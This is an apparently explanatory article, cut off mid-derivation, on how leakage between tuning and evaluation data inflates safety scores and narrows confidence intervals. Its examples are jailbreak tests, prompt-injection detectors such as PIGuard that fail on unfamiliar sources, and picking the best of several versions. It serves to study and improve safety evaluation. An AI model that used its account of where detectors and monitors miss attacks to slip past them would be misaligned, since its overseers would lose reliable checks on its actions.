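# Leakage between tuning and evaluation data, and what it does to confidence intervals

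## Dataset roles and what a confidence interval promises

Leakage between tuning and evaluation data occurs when information about the data used to test a machine-learning system has also shaped the system. This flaw matters in AI safety because developers and outside evaluators judge safeguards largely by test scores, such as the share of attacks that get past a model or the share of harmful messages that a filter flags. They often publish the score with a confidence interval, a range around the measured value that should contain the true value in a stated share of studies, usually 95%. The usual formula for that range assumes that nobody used the test data to build or choose the system. If somebody did, the score tends to be too favourable, and the interval is centred on the wrong value but is no wider than normal.

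Suppose a company runs a chatbot on a language model that it cannot retrain. It can change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each user's message. Its safety team wants a system prompt that makes the model resist jailbreaks, which are requests worded to extract harmful help that the model would otherwise refuse. The team collects 1,000 harmful prompts from one source, such as the logs of an exercise in which hired testers attacked the chatbot. It sets aside 400 of them at random, unread, and uses the other 600 to write and revise the system prompt. Then it freezes the wording, tests the chatbot once on the 400 prompts, and counts 40 harmful answers. The attack success rate, the share of attacks that get the unwanted behaviour, is 40/400, or 10%.

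In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) optimised a one-sentence safety instruction for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. Their original benchmark had only 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, too few to divide three ways, so they used a stronger model to expand it to 300 pairs and made three separate splits of 100. They used one split to run the optimiser, used another to set its defaults and pick out promising versions of the instruction, and kept the last for rescoring those versions. With the original instruction, the attack success rate was about 14–15% on every split.

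### Four roles for data

What separates one role from another is the set of things that the data may influence.

| Role | What the data may influence | In the 400-prompt case |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's weights | The model developer's text corpus and fine-tuning data, which the safety team never handles |
| Tuning | Any choice about the system: prompt wording, settings, saved versions (checkpoints), filters | The prompts that the team tries out while rewriting |
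| Calibration | Only a decision threshold, or an estimate of a grader's error rates | Answers that people label by hand, so that the team learns how often its automated grader is wrong |
| Evaluation | Only the reported score and its interval | The 400 locked prompts |

A dataset's role depends on how people use it, whatever it is called. If the team rewrites the system prompt because it dislikes the 10% result, the 400 prompts become tuning data, and the next score on them is no longer a score on held-out data. Calibration has its own row because a threshold is also a choice, and fitting it on the evaluation split can make a detector look better than it is, much as tuning a prompt on that split can for a chatbot.

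A dataset's name does not reliably show how it was used. Many textbooks call the tuning data the "validation set" or "development set". Other authors use "validation" for the last check on untouched data, and some swap "validation" and "test". Dherin and colleagues call the split on which they selected candidates "eval", and use "final validation" for scoring on their test split. In a tutorial for engineering students, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, Krishnamachari (2026) advises picking thresholds on validation data, so "validation" there also covers calibration. A reader who sees an attack success rate "on the validation set" cannot tell whether the figure is clean unless the authors state what else they did with that set.

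### From 40 successes to an interval

The team uses the 400 prompts to estimate the probability $p$ that its frozen system would fail on a new prompt from the same source. This probability is the target quantity, the true value that the interval should contain. Much current practice on error bars for language models comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which sets up the problem the same way. Miller treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population, and the average score as an estimate of the average over that population.

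The derivation is short. Score each prompt 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. A variable that equals 1 with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. Variances of independent variables add, so the number of successes among $n$ prompts has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing the count by $n$ gives the sample proportion $\hat p$ and divides the variance by $n^2$, which leaves $p(1-p)/n$. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the sample proportion and the truth:

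$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a true rate of 10% and 400 prompts, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/400} = 0.015$, or 1.5 percentage points. When $n$ is large, the sample proportion approximately follows a bell curve centered on $p$, so about 95% of samples give a proportion within 1.96 standard errors of $p$. The team therefore reports $\hat p \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$, using its measured 10% in place of the unknown $p$ to calculate the standard error. The resulting interval is 10% plus or minus 2.9 points, or 7.1% to 12.9%.

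The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the procedure that produces the interval. If a thousand teams each drew a fresh 400 prompts from the same source, ran the same frozen system and computed an interval by the same method, their intervals would differ, but about 950 of them should contain the true rate. Statisticians call that share the coverage. Nobody can check a procedure's coverage by looking at a single published interval, which is why the conditions behind the formula matter so much.

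The interval also depends on which quantity is being estimated. NIST's 2026 publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a test's fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider universe of similar questions). The simple average with the usual standard error gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but a needlessly wide one for benchmark accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

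Miller splits the variance of a score into the spread in difficulty between questions and the randomness in each answer. Answers are random because a model that samples its words may refuse a prompt on one run and comply on the next. Asking each prompt many times averages away this randomness, which is enough for someone who cares only about these 400 prompts. For someone who cares about new prompts, the spread in difficulty still adds uncertainty that repeats can't remove. In Miller's worked example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, even unlimited repeats remove only two thirds of the variance.

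Dherin and colleagues report fixed-set intervals. They drew five answers to each test prompt and computed the intervals from the variation between the five repeats. For their strongest candidate of one type, the attack success rate fell by 3.86 points, with a 95% interval from 0.99 to 6.73. That interval reflects the noise from generating and grading answers to the same 100 harmful requests. It does not include how much the improvement would vary with another 100 requests, which is probably the more important variation for a claim about requests in general.

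### Small samples and rates near zero

The bell curve is a poor approximation when successes are few. Suppose a system has a true attack success rate of 1% and a team tests it on 100 prompts. The chance of seeing no successes is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. When that happens, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval is the single point 0% and misses the true rate. Coverage is therefore about 63% instead of 95%. With 400 prompts, coverage is still only about 91%, though it would be very nearly 95% if the true rate were 10%.

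In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) respond to the practice Miller recommends. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which supplies the bell curve.) They simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true rates, spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. They decline to name a sample size above which the usual formula is safe. The figures for 1% and 10% support that decision, since 400 prompts are plenty for a rate of 10% but too few for a rate of 1%.

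They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which keeps every candidate value of $p$ that lies within 1.96 of *its own* standard errors from the measured proportion. With $z = 1.96$ its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 40 successes in 400, the Wilson interval is 7.4% to 13.3%, close to the simple interval but shifted slightly upward. For 0 in 400 it is 0% to 0.95%, whereas the simple formula gives 0% with no uncertainty. The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact, is calculated from the binomial distribution and has at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate. Its upper limit for 0 in 400 is 0.92%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson because the exact interval is usually wider than necessary, though an evaluator who needs coverage never to fall below 95% may accept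 the extra width. These methods address small counts but do not correct for leakage.

### The two assumptions behind the formula

The derivation above used two facts about the 400-prompt case that are easy to pass over.

- **The fixed-system assumption.** The team settled the system without using any information about the evaluation items.
- **The random-draw assumption.** The items are independent draws from the population that the claim is about.

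The fixed-system assumption entered with the phrase "equals 1 with probability $p$". Write $S$ for the finished system and $p(S)$ for its true attack success rate on new prompts. If the team chose $S$ without reference to the 400 prompts, those prompts are to $S$ what any other prompts from the source would be, and the expected score equals the truth:

$$E[\hat p \mid S] = p(S)$$

If the 400 prompts helped to determine $S$, the equality has no basis, because somebody arrived at the system by looking at those particular prompts.

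An extreme example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the team pastes all 400 evaluation prompts into the system prompt with an instruction to refuse them, and the model obeys. None of the 400 then succeeds, and the exact interval runs from 0% to 0.92%. If the instruction has no effect on anything else, new prompts still succeed 10% of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but the true rate is more than ten times the interval's upper limit. Real cases are milder and harder to spot, such as when a team reads the evaluation prompts and adds a sentence to the system prompt about a trick that half of them use.

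Adding the variances assumed that the draws were random. The simplest way to violate that assumption is to count the same thing more than once. If the safety team asks each of its 400 prompts five times and enters $n = 2{,}000$ into the formula, the standard error drops from 1.5 points to 0.7 even though no prompts were added. Krishnamachari calls this pseudoreplication and gives the example of a student who simulates one computer network, records a million packets and claims a million observations. Miller's remedy for repeated answers is to average them within each question and then compute the standard error across the questions.

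Prompts can also be distinct but not independent, as when many come from one template. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found that coverage of nominal 95% intervals fell from 0.99 to 0.51 when 100 mathematics problems came from 10 templates instead of 100. The average score stayed almost unbiased in that experiment, but the interval was far too narrow. A breach of the fixed-system assumption shifts the score itself, and widening the interval to account for clustering would not correct that shift.

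### Leakage, contamination and distribution shift

Leakage is any path by which information about the evaluation split influences the system or the choices behind the reported score, which violates the fixed-system assumption. The information may be the text of the prompts or only a score. If a team runs six system prompts on the 400 prompts and reports the best result, that is leakage even if the team never reads the 400 prompts, because it used their scores to choose the system prompt.

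Krishnamachari defines leakage more narrowly, as information from the test set influencing the model, and calls it the most common cause of inflated results. He gives no count, so that ranking is his judgement as a teacher. But it is hard to dispute his point that if every parameter was tuned on the workload that produced the headline numbers, those numbers "measure tuning, not generalization".

Evaluators can cause leakage as well as developers. To find the upper limit of a model's ability, an evaluator will reword prompts over several runs and may revise the grading rules after seeing early answers. Government AI institutes treat this as legitimate in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), joint guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They also warn that the process can overfit, and they ask evaluators to document what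 changed in each iteration, why, and how the result moved. This log lets an outsider see that the evaluation questions guided the choices, but it does not restore the interval's coverage. The guidance excludes safeguard and red-team testing, so it does not apply to tests of jailbreak resistance like the 400-prompt case.

Pretraining contamination means that the test items were already in the corpus on which the developer trained the model. NIST opened an evaluation programme in July 2026 that uses datasets closed to model developers to avoid this. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports the agency's concern that benchmark data get into training sets by accident and inflate measured performance. Under the wide definition, contamination is a form of leakage, since the evaluation items have influenced the system. But unlike leakage from tuning, it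 is outside the safety team's control. The team can keep its 400 prompts strictly locked up and still test a model that was trained on half of them two years earlier. Contamination also predates the team's work, so it affects the scores of both the old and the new system prompt. Some of the effect may therefore cancel when the team compares the two, whereas leakage from tuning favours only the system that the team tuned.

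Distribution shift means that the data in use differ in kind from the data in the test. It breaches the random-draw assumption, even if the evaluation split is untouched and the calculation is correct. The team's 10% holds for prompts like those its hired testers wrote. If attackers on the internet write in other languages, or spread a request over twenty messages, the interval of 7.1% to 12.9% does not apply to their prompts. Dherin and colleagues checked for this separately by running their optimised instructions on two outside benchmarks, and found that no single optimisation method carried over uniformly.

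The three faults overlap in places. The institutes' guidance counts training on a benchmark's *formats* as a contamination risk, alongside training on its contents. If a model has trained on thousands of questions in the style of a test but on none of the actual items, the contamination is close to a mismatch between the test and the world. All three faults can also make a system do worse on fresh prompts than on the published ones.

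Suppose that some months later the team tests its frozen system on 400 new prompts and 64 succeed, a rate of 16%. The gap of 6 points has a standard error of about 2.4, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. As a control, the team can run the original, untuned system prompt on both sets. If its rate also rises by about 6 points, tuning probably didn't cause the gap. Either the new prompts are more effective attacks (shift), or the model was trained on the old ones (contamination). If the untuned prompt does equally well on both sets, leakage during tuning becomes the leading explanation. To separate contamination from shift, the team could ask the original testers to write new prompts to the original brief. The control is weak at this sample size. If the untuned prompt fails about a quarter of the time, the difference between the two gaps has a standard error of almost 4 points, or somewhat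 less once the team accounts for having run both system prompts on the same items.

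## Examples and sources shared by tuning and evaluation data

In the 400-prompt case, the safety team split 1,000 harmful prompts at random and left 400 of them unread. This separates tuning from evaluation only if the prompts are unrelated to one another, and prompts logged during an attack exercise seldom are. A tester who fails to get an answer usually rewords the request and tries again. Suppose every request appears in exactly two wordings. Since 60% of the prompts go to tuning, about 60% of the evaluation prompts have their other wording in the tuning split. With three wordings per request, about 84% have at least one other wording there, and with ten, almost all do. Even if nobody reads the evaluation prompts, the team will be measuring how well its system prompt handles requests it has already worked on, unless it assigns all wordings of a request to the same side.

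### Three degrees of sharing

Tuning and evaluation data can have identical items in common, or near-duplicates, or only a source.

Identical items are prompts that appear word for word in both the tuning and evaluation data. They often arise when someone merges public collections containing prompts copied from one another, and a text search finds them. Near-duplicates differ in wording but pose the same problem to the system. Examples are paraphrases, prompts filled in from one template, and a single harmful request wrapped in several jailbreaks. A text search misses most of these. Items that share only a source may contain entirely different requests, but the same people or program wrote them, so they tend to have the same length, layout and vocabulary. A detector can learn these traits instead of what an attack looks like.

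*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) sorts leakage into eight types under three headings. It covers research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim.

| Heading | Types of leakage |
|---|---|
| No clean separation of training and test data | No test set at all; pre-processing fitted on both sets; input variables selected on both sets; duplicates in both sets |
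| Illegitimate inputs | The model uses information that it would not have in practice (one type, without subdivisions) |
| Test set not drawn from the distribution of interest | Test data older than the training data; non-independence between training and test items; sampling bias in the test set |

Identical items are duplicates in this scheme, and near-duplicates fall between duplicates and non-independence. DataEval's *Data Leakage*, a page of software documentation, treats duplicates and non-independence as one phenomenon at two levels, the single item and the unit it comes from, such as a patient or a burst of video. One of Kapoor and Narayanan's examples of non-independence is a tissue-image study in which researchers claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but tested the model on patients from the training data.

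In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. Their list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by its latest update in May 2024. They compiled it from 41 papers, nearly all by other researchers, and one review of legal prediction studies contributed 156 of the 648. Kapoor and Narayanan regard their survey as a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read a paper's text but not its code. The survey does not give a rate, since many entries don't state how many papers the reviewers examined, and it does not cover safety testing.

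In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) looked for leakage and eight other pitfalls in 72 papers from leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. All of the papers either used language models for security work or tested the security and safety of the models themselves. Two reviewers read each paper. They found leakage throughout 15 papers and in part of 5 more, and judged it likely in another 27, for a total of 47 papers (65%). (A later passage in *Chasing Shadows* gives 57%, which does not match these counts.) Only 10 of the 47 discussed the problem.

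The 27 "likely" cases should be treated with caution, because reviewers could choose that label if, for example, the test data were online before the model's training cut-off, which makes pretraining contamination possible but does not show that it happened. Evertz and colleagues tested seven models on PrimeVul, a public dataset of software vulnerabilities, by giving each model the first half of 100 commit messages and 100 functions. No model completed any of them correctly. A model may still have trained on a text it cannot recite, but the safer figure is probably the 20 papers with full or partial leakage, 28% of the total.

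### The shift in the score

Suppose a detector flags a share $p$ of new harmful items and a share $p+d$ of the items that its developers also used for tuning. If shared items make up a fraction $c$ of the evaluation split, the expected score is

$$E[\hat p] = (1-c)\,p + c\,(p+d) = p + cd$$

The score is therefore too high by $cd$ on average. A larger evaluation split with the same fraction of shared items has the same bias, but its standard error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of items. As the split grows, the confidence interval narrows around $p+cd$ and eventually excludes $p$.

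Suppose a detector has a true detection rate of 80% but flags 98% of the evaluation items that also appeared in the tuning data. If those items make up one fifth of the evaluation data, then $c = 0.2$ and $d = 0.18$, and the expected score is 83.6%, 3.6 points too high. With 500 items, the standard error is about 1.66 points, so the centre of the interval is on average 2.17 standard errors above the true rate. The interval extends only 1.96 standard errors below its centre, so it contains 80% only if the score falls by chance at least 0.21 standard errors below its expected value, which happens about 42% of the time. With 2,000 items, the same shift is 4.3 standard errors.

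| Evaluation items | Typical 95% interval | Coverage of the true 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83.6% ± 7.3 points | about 78% |
| 500 | 83.6% ± 3.2 points | about 42% |
| 2,000 | 83.6% ± 1.6 points | about 1% |

Coverage falls to one half at about 400 items, where the shift equals half the width of the interval. Collecting more data narrows the interval but leaves it centered on the wrong value.

For an attack success rate, where lower is safer, $d$ is negative. Suppose 80 of the safety team's 400 evaluation prompts have a twin in the tuning data, and the finished chatbot fails on 2% of those 80 but on 10% of new prompts. The expected score is then 8.4%, and the usual interval contains the true 10% in about 77% of studies. Coverage drops less than it did for the detector, mainly because the shift is only 1.6 points.

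The size of $d$ probably depends on how much the system can retain. Fine-tuning can store thousands of examples in a classifier's weights, whereas a one-sentence safety instruction, like those that Dherin and colleagues optimised, can hold very little. No detector can flag more than 100% of the shared items, so $d$ is at most $1-p$, and the shift is at most $c(1-p)$. For a detector with a true rate of 80% and one fifth of its items shared, the shift is at most 4 percentage points.

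Evertz and colleagues tested how the score grows with the share of leaked items. They fine-tuned CodeT5+, a language model for code, to detect vulnerable functions in three public datasets, then trained further copies with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the test set added to the training data. They measured F1, which combines the share of vulnerable functions the model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Leaking 20% of the test set raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and the rise was close to linear in the leaked share, as the formula predicts. If the formula applied exactly, $d$ would be between 0.4 and 0.55, about half the scale, but it applies only roughly because F1 is not an average over items. A small part of the gain may also come from having more training data, since the leaked functions were added to the training set and did not replace other functions.

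*Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (Shulman, 2026) tests the effect of near-duplicates on a small neural network that learned to predict the motion of a miniature drone from 16,000 short snippets of flight recordings. In the leaky version, Shulman replaced a quarter of the snippets with others from the flights in the evaluation split. The replacements excluded the test's exact starting points, but 90.5% of them came from within a stretch of flight that the test covered. The prediction error after one second fell by 12.1%, from 0.299 to 0.262 metres. The 95% interval for the difference, −0.0735 to 0.0011 metres, just included zero, so the result was negative by the rule Shulman had registered in advance. The intervals after half a second and after two seconds excluded zero. Near-duplicates probably did help the model, but 26 flights and 20 training runs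 were too few to say by how much.

### Related items within the evaluation split

Near-duplicates cause a different problem when they sit side by side in the evaluation split. The score then stays about right, but the interval is too narrow, as Qiu found with mathematics problems from a handful of templates. The loss of information has a simple formula. Suppose the items come in groups of $m$, each item's score has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two scores in the same group have correlation $r$. The total score of a group has $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, which add up to

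$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\,r\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[\,1+(m-1)r\,]$$

Independent items would give $m\sigma^2$. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of items by it gives the number of independent items that would carry the same information.

For example, an evaluator writes 10 paraphrases of each of 50 harmful requests, for 500 prompts in all. If the outcomes for two paraphrases of the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$, so the 500 prompts provide about as much information as 91 independent ones. The correct interval is about 2.3 times as wide as the usual formula gives, and the nominal 95% interval covers the true value only about 60% of the time. Writing more paraphrases hardly helps, because even an unlimited number per request would provide no more information than $50/0.5 = 100$ independent prompts.

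The shift and the false precision often occur together, because a random split puts members of the same group on both sides. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, found both in a study of 32.5 million lines of code from 120 software projects. Programmers add and remove lines in batches, so lines from the same batch tend to be removed together. Gurov measured how well a model ranked lines within a project by how soon they would be removed, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.71 when the training and test lines came from different files but could still come from the same batch, and 0.61 under a stricter separation. Gurov also tested which of fifteen properties of a line affected its survival, and nine of the effects looked significant only when every line was treated as an independent observation.

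### Leaving out a whole dataset

If two splits share a source but no items, a search for matching items won't reveal the connection. The way to measure its effect is to keep an entire source out of the training data and test on it. Fomin (2026) did this in *When Benchmarks Lie* for detectors of malicious prompts, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email, a web page or other text that the model will read. The detectors were linear probes, simple classifiers whose input is a language model's internal activations as it processes a prompt.

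Fomin scored the detectors in two ways. For standard cross-validation, Fomin shuffled all the prompts together, split them into five parts, and tested the detectors on each part after training them on the other four. Every dataset therefore appeared in both the training and test data. For the leave-one-dataset-out test, Fomin trained the detectors on all the datasets but one, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. In both cases Fomin measured AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random harmless one.

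For detectors using activations from Llama-3.1-8B, cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.996 and leave-one-dataset-out gave 0.912, a gap of 8.4 points. Across four models from three families, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. The cross-validation AUC was above 0.99 in every case, so it could not be used to predict which detectors would perform well on unfamiliar data.

The gap also varied widely between datasets. For six of them, Fomin could compare accuracy on the dataset's official test split with leave-one-out accuracy. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points on safeguard, from 97.9% to 96.7%, but by 25.4 points on jayavibhav, from 94.5% to 69.1%. On Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, it fell from 99.5% to 79.4%. All Mosscap prompts contain the same system prompt about the same secret password, so a detector trained on some of them can classify the rest just by recognising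 that text.

Other datasets are nearly as recognisable. A separate classifier could tell from the activations which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising the source is often enough to label a prompt correctly. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was still 12.5 points in five datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts. Removing the features that looked most like dataset markers hardly changed the result, and Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap. Seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their training sources also failed to close it.

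The confidence interval for the leave-one-dataset-out result is also too narrow for claims about attacks from a new source. Fomin reports an AUC of 0.912 with a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915, which treats 105,034 prompts as independent. But accuracy on the held-out dataset ranged from 43% to almost 100%. For a claim about a source that nobody has collected yet, the relevant sample size is the number of datasets, which was 17 after Fomin merged a very small one into another. Their average accuracy was 80.6%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points, which gives an interval of roughly 72% to 89%. Counting prompts instead gives 81.8% plus or minus 0.2 points. The wider interval is only a rough guide, since the datasets are not a random sample, but it is much closer to what Fomin's data can support about a new source.

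### An audit of a released detector

Most teams that need a detector take one that somebody else has trained, and compare candidates by their published benchmark scores. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested whether those scores predict how well a detector protects an AI agent. The detectors in question screen whatever a tool returns, such as an email or a database record, before the agent reads it. Liu ran fifteen of them and compared the share of injections that each one caught at a false-positive rate of 1%. (Liu set that threshold on the same harmless inputs that went into the score, which favours the detectors.)

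The detector PIGuard came first on BIPIA, a benchmark of attack strings hidden in emails, tables and answers to coding questions. PIGuard's developers have published their training data, which contains 1,116 labelled BIPIA inputs with the surrounding email, table or code. BIPIA's attack strings are split into a training half and a test half. Liu searched PIGuard's training data and found 65 of the training half's 75 text attacks and 6 of its 50 code attacks, but none from the test half.

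PIGuard caught 97.9% of the injections across all of BIPIA's attack strings, and 95.1% (95% interval 93.1% to 96.1%) on strings from the test half only, which were not in its training data. A difference this small counts as a success by the usual standard. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks for agents, PIGuard caught 2.1% of the injections (95% interval 0.0% to 4.4%) and ranked thirteenth of fifteen detectors. The interval around the BIPIA score does not account for this failure, because it covers only new combinations of BIPIA's own strings and contexts.

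Liu also tested shared strings in unfamiliar surroundings. PIGuard's training data include 53 of the 62 attack strings from another collection, InjecAgent, but only as short standalone prompts. Liu inserted all 62 into product names in τ-bench, a simulation of customer-service work, so that every attack appeared in the same kind of record. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the injections whose string was in its training data and 55.8% of those whose string was not. Liu concludes that training on an attack string does not help when the surrounding text is new.

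That conclusion may well be right, but only nine strings were absent from the training data. There are many more injected records, but records with the same string are near-duplicates, so the design effect applies to them. At the extreme, PIGuard might always catch a given string or always miss it, whatever the product. The 55.8% would then have a standard error of about 17 points, and the data would be compatible with even a 30-point benefit from training on a string.

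Horizon-Labs, the detector that led on both agent benchmarks, supports Liu's broader point that the form of the training inputs matters more than the specific strings in them. It caught 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and 100% of those in τ-bench, but only 37.7% on BIPIA. Liu searched the five most relevant of its training datasets and found no attack strings or templates from any of the benchmarks, but the datasets do contain tool output with instructions planted in it.

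### Leakage or distribution shift?

PIGuard's 2.1% on AgentDojo may reflect only distribution shift, because AgentDojo contains a different kind of text. In that case, the 95.1% on BIPIA would be a valid held-out score. Distribution shift may also explain the results of Fomin's study, since testing on a left-out dataset deliberately changes the distribution.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the score is meant to estimate. If the claim is that PIGuard catches new attack strings in material like BIPIA's, then the developers were right to train on one half and test on the other. Kapoor and Narayanan write that related training and test items are not leakage if the claim concerns a population with the same relations in it. Shulman likewise accepts that a random split of flight snippets can give a valid answer about familiar flights, though not about a new one. But people who publish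 detector scores usually claim more. Liu cites Mozilla.ai's 2025 comparison of nine open detectors, which used BIPIA's email and table tasks and concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively. For a claim that broad, the shared source is leakage, because the training data carried information about the test items that it does not carry about injections in general.

Even so, it matters how much of a gap comes from shared items, because removing duplicates can fix only that part. In the BIPIA results, the fall from 97.9% to 95.1% is the closest to a pure effect of shared strings, since the source stays the same. Verbatim copies can explain at most about 2 of those 2.8 points, because they make up no more than 43% of the strings and $d$ cannot exceed 4.9 points when 95.1% of the unseen strings are already caught. The rest presumably comes from paraphrases that Liu's search missed,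 from easier strings in the training half, or from chance.

The 95.1% may be inflated too, because PIGuard's training data also contain 31% of BIPIA's harmless emails and 22% of its harmless code contexts. Training on these examples may have made the detector less likely to flag them falsely. That would have allowed a lower threshold at the same 1% false-positive rate, and so a higher detection rate. Nobody has measured this effect, but a test on BIPIA with emails and code that are not in the training data would measure it.

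The remaining 93-point gap, from 95.1% on BIPIA to 2.1% on AgentDojo, is mostly due to the source rather than to shared items. The gap might also reflect harder attacks in AgentDojo, though Horizon-Labs scores 82.2% there, so a detector of modest size can catch most of them.

Difficulty is not a plausible explanation for the gap in Fomin's comparison, because Fomin scored the same datasets both ways. Jayavibhav's prompts were equally hard whether or not the detector had trained on other prompts from that dataset, although the two accuracy figures come from somewhat different samples of it. Exact copies in different datasets do not explain the gap either. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, had an exact copy in another dataset. The copy stays in the training data when the prompt's own dataset is left out, so it can raise both scores, although Fomin suggests that leaving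 out a dataset eliminates this leakage. Fomin also notes that removing the copies would probably widen the gap. Near-duplicates within a dataset can contribute to the gap, because cross-validation puts them in both the training and test data, while leaving out the dataset removes them all from training. Fomin shows that prompts from one dataset resemble each other more than prompts from different datasets do, but does not count the near-duplicates within each dataset. The gap of 8.0 to 16.5 points therefore combines the effects of near-duplicates and shared style in unknown proportions.

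A large drop in score on a new source does not by itself prove that shared items had raised the old score. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) chose a threshold for each of three released detectors on one dataset of standalone prompts and kept it fixed while testing on other kinds of attack. After removing duplicates, Biswas found no near-duplicates between the datasets, yet the share of attacks that the detectors missed still ranged from 1% to 97%. It is unknown whether the detectors had been trained on any of those datasets because, according to Liu, their developers publish too little about the training data for an audit.

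## Reporting the best of several versions on the data that chose it

Even when its tuning and evaluation data are unrelated, a team can publish a score that is too good by testing several versions on the evaluation data and reporting the best. Suppose the safety team writes 20 system prompts using the tuning split and freezes them. It runs each version once on the 400 evaluation prompts, then publishes the lowest attack success rate with the usual confidence interval. Choosing a version by its evaluation score turns the evaluation split into tuning data, even though nobody on the team reads an evaluation prompt or revises a frozen version.

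Twenty versions is a modest number, since two wordings of the system prompt, five settings for the randomness of the model's answers and two output filters give 20 combinations. The same arithmetic applies to the saved checkpoints of a classifier, provided the team fixes the whole list before it sees any scores. Versions that the team designs after seeing earlier scores need a different analysis.

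### Why the lowest score is too low

If all 20 versions are equally good, with a true attack success rate of 10%, each version's score is unbiased, meaning that it averages 10% over many repeated studies. The lowest of the 20 scores is never higher than version 1's score and is lower in most studies, so its average must be below 10%.

The best-scoring version's score tends to overstate its true performance, an effect known as the winner's curse. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) explain in *Inference conditional on selection* that a version is most likely to win when its score is unusually favourable by chance. The winner among 20 equally good versions has usually had good luck, while a version named in advance is as likely to have had bad luck as good.

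If the errors of the 20 versions are independent and follow a bell curve, the lowest of the 20 scores lies on average 1.87 standard errors below the mean. The standard error for 400 prompts is 1.5 points, so the bias is 2.8 points and the winning score averages about 7.2%. The usual interval around 7.2% runs from 4.7% to 9.7% and excludes the true rate of 10%. If the team ran the winner on 400 new prompts, its expected score would be 10%.

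To find the coverage, measure each version's error in standard errors and call it $z_i$. The interval around the winning score contains the true rate if the lowest $z_i$ lies between −1.96 and 1.96. For the lowest value to be above −1.96, all $k$ values must be above it, which has probability $0.975^k$. From this we subtract the probability that all $k$ values are above 1.96, because then even the winner's interval lies too high:

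$$\text{coverage} = 0.975^k - 0.025^k$$

A safety claim usually gives only an upper bound, such as "the attack success rate is at most 12.5%, with 95% confidence". The bound is the score plus 1.645 standard errors, so it falls below the true rate whenever the lowest $z_i$ is below −1.645. Its coverage is therefore $0.95^k$.

| Equally good versions | Average winning score (true rate 10%) | Coverage of the 95% interval | Coverage of the 95% upper bound |
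|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 9.2% | 95% | 90% |
| 5 | 8.3% | 88% | 77% |
| 20 | 7.2% | 60% | 36% |
| 100 | 6.2% | 8% | 0.6% |

With two versions, the interval's coverage is still exactly 95%, but its misses are no longer balanced. An interval for a single version lies entirely below the true rate in 2.5% of studies and entirely above it in another 2.5%. When the team picks the lower of two scores, these shares become 4.94% and 0.06%. Checking only the two-sided coverage would not reveal that the upper bound now falls below the true rate about twice as often as it should.

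The formulas assume the team knows the true standard error. In practice, the team estimates it from the winning score, and a score that is too low also makes the interval too narrow. For 20 versions and 400 prompts, this reduces the simple interval's coverage from the formula's 60% to about 48%. The Wilson interval does not have this problem and covers the true rate about 62% of the time.

### Sample size and shared errors

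Neither coverage formula includes the number of prompts. If the team uses 1,600 prompts instead of 400, the standard error halves to 0.75 points and the average winning score rises to 8.6%, which halves its error in points. The interval is also half as wide, so it still contains the true rate in only 60% of studies. When tuning and evaluation data share items, however, coverage falls as the split grows.

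Independent errors are the worst case among those that matter here, and the team's versions would probably not have them, because all 20 face the same 400 prompts. If the sample happens to contain many strong attacks, every version scores badly. Suppose any two versions' scores have correlation $\rho$. Each error can then be written as a shared part $G$ and a private part $\varepsilon_i$, both with mean zero and variance one:

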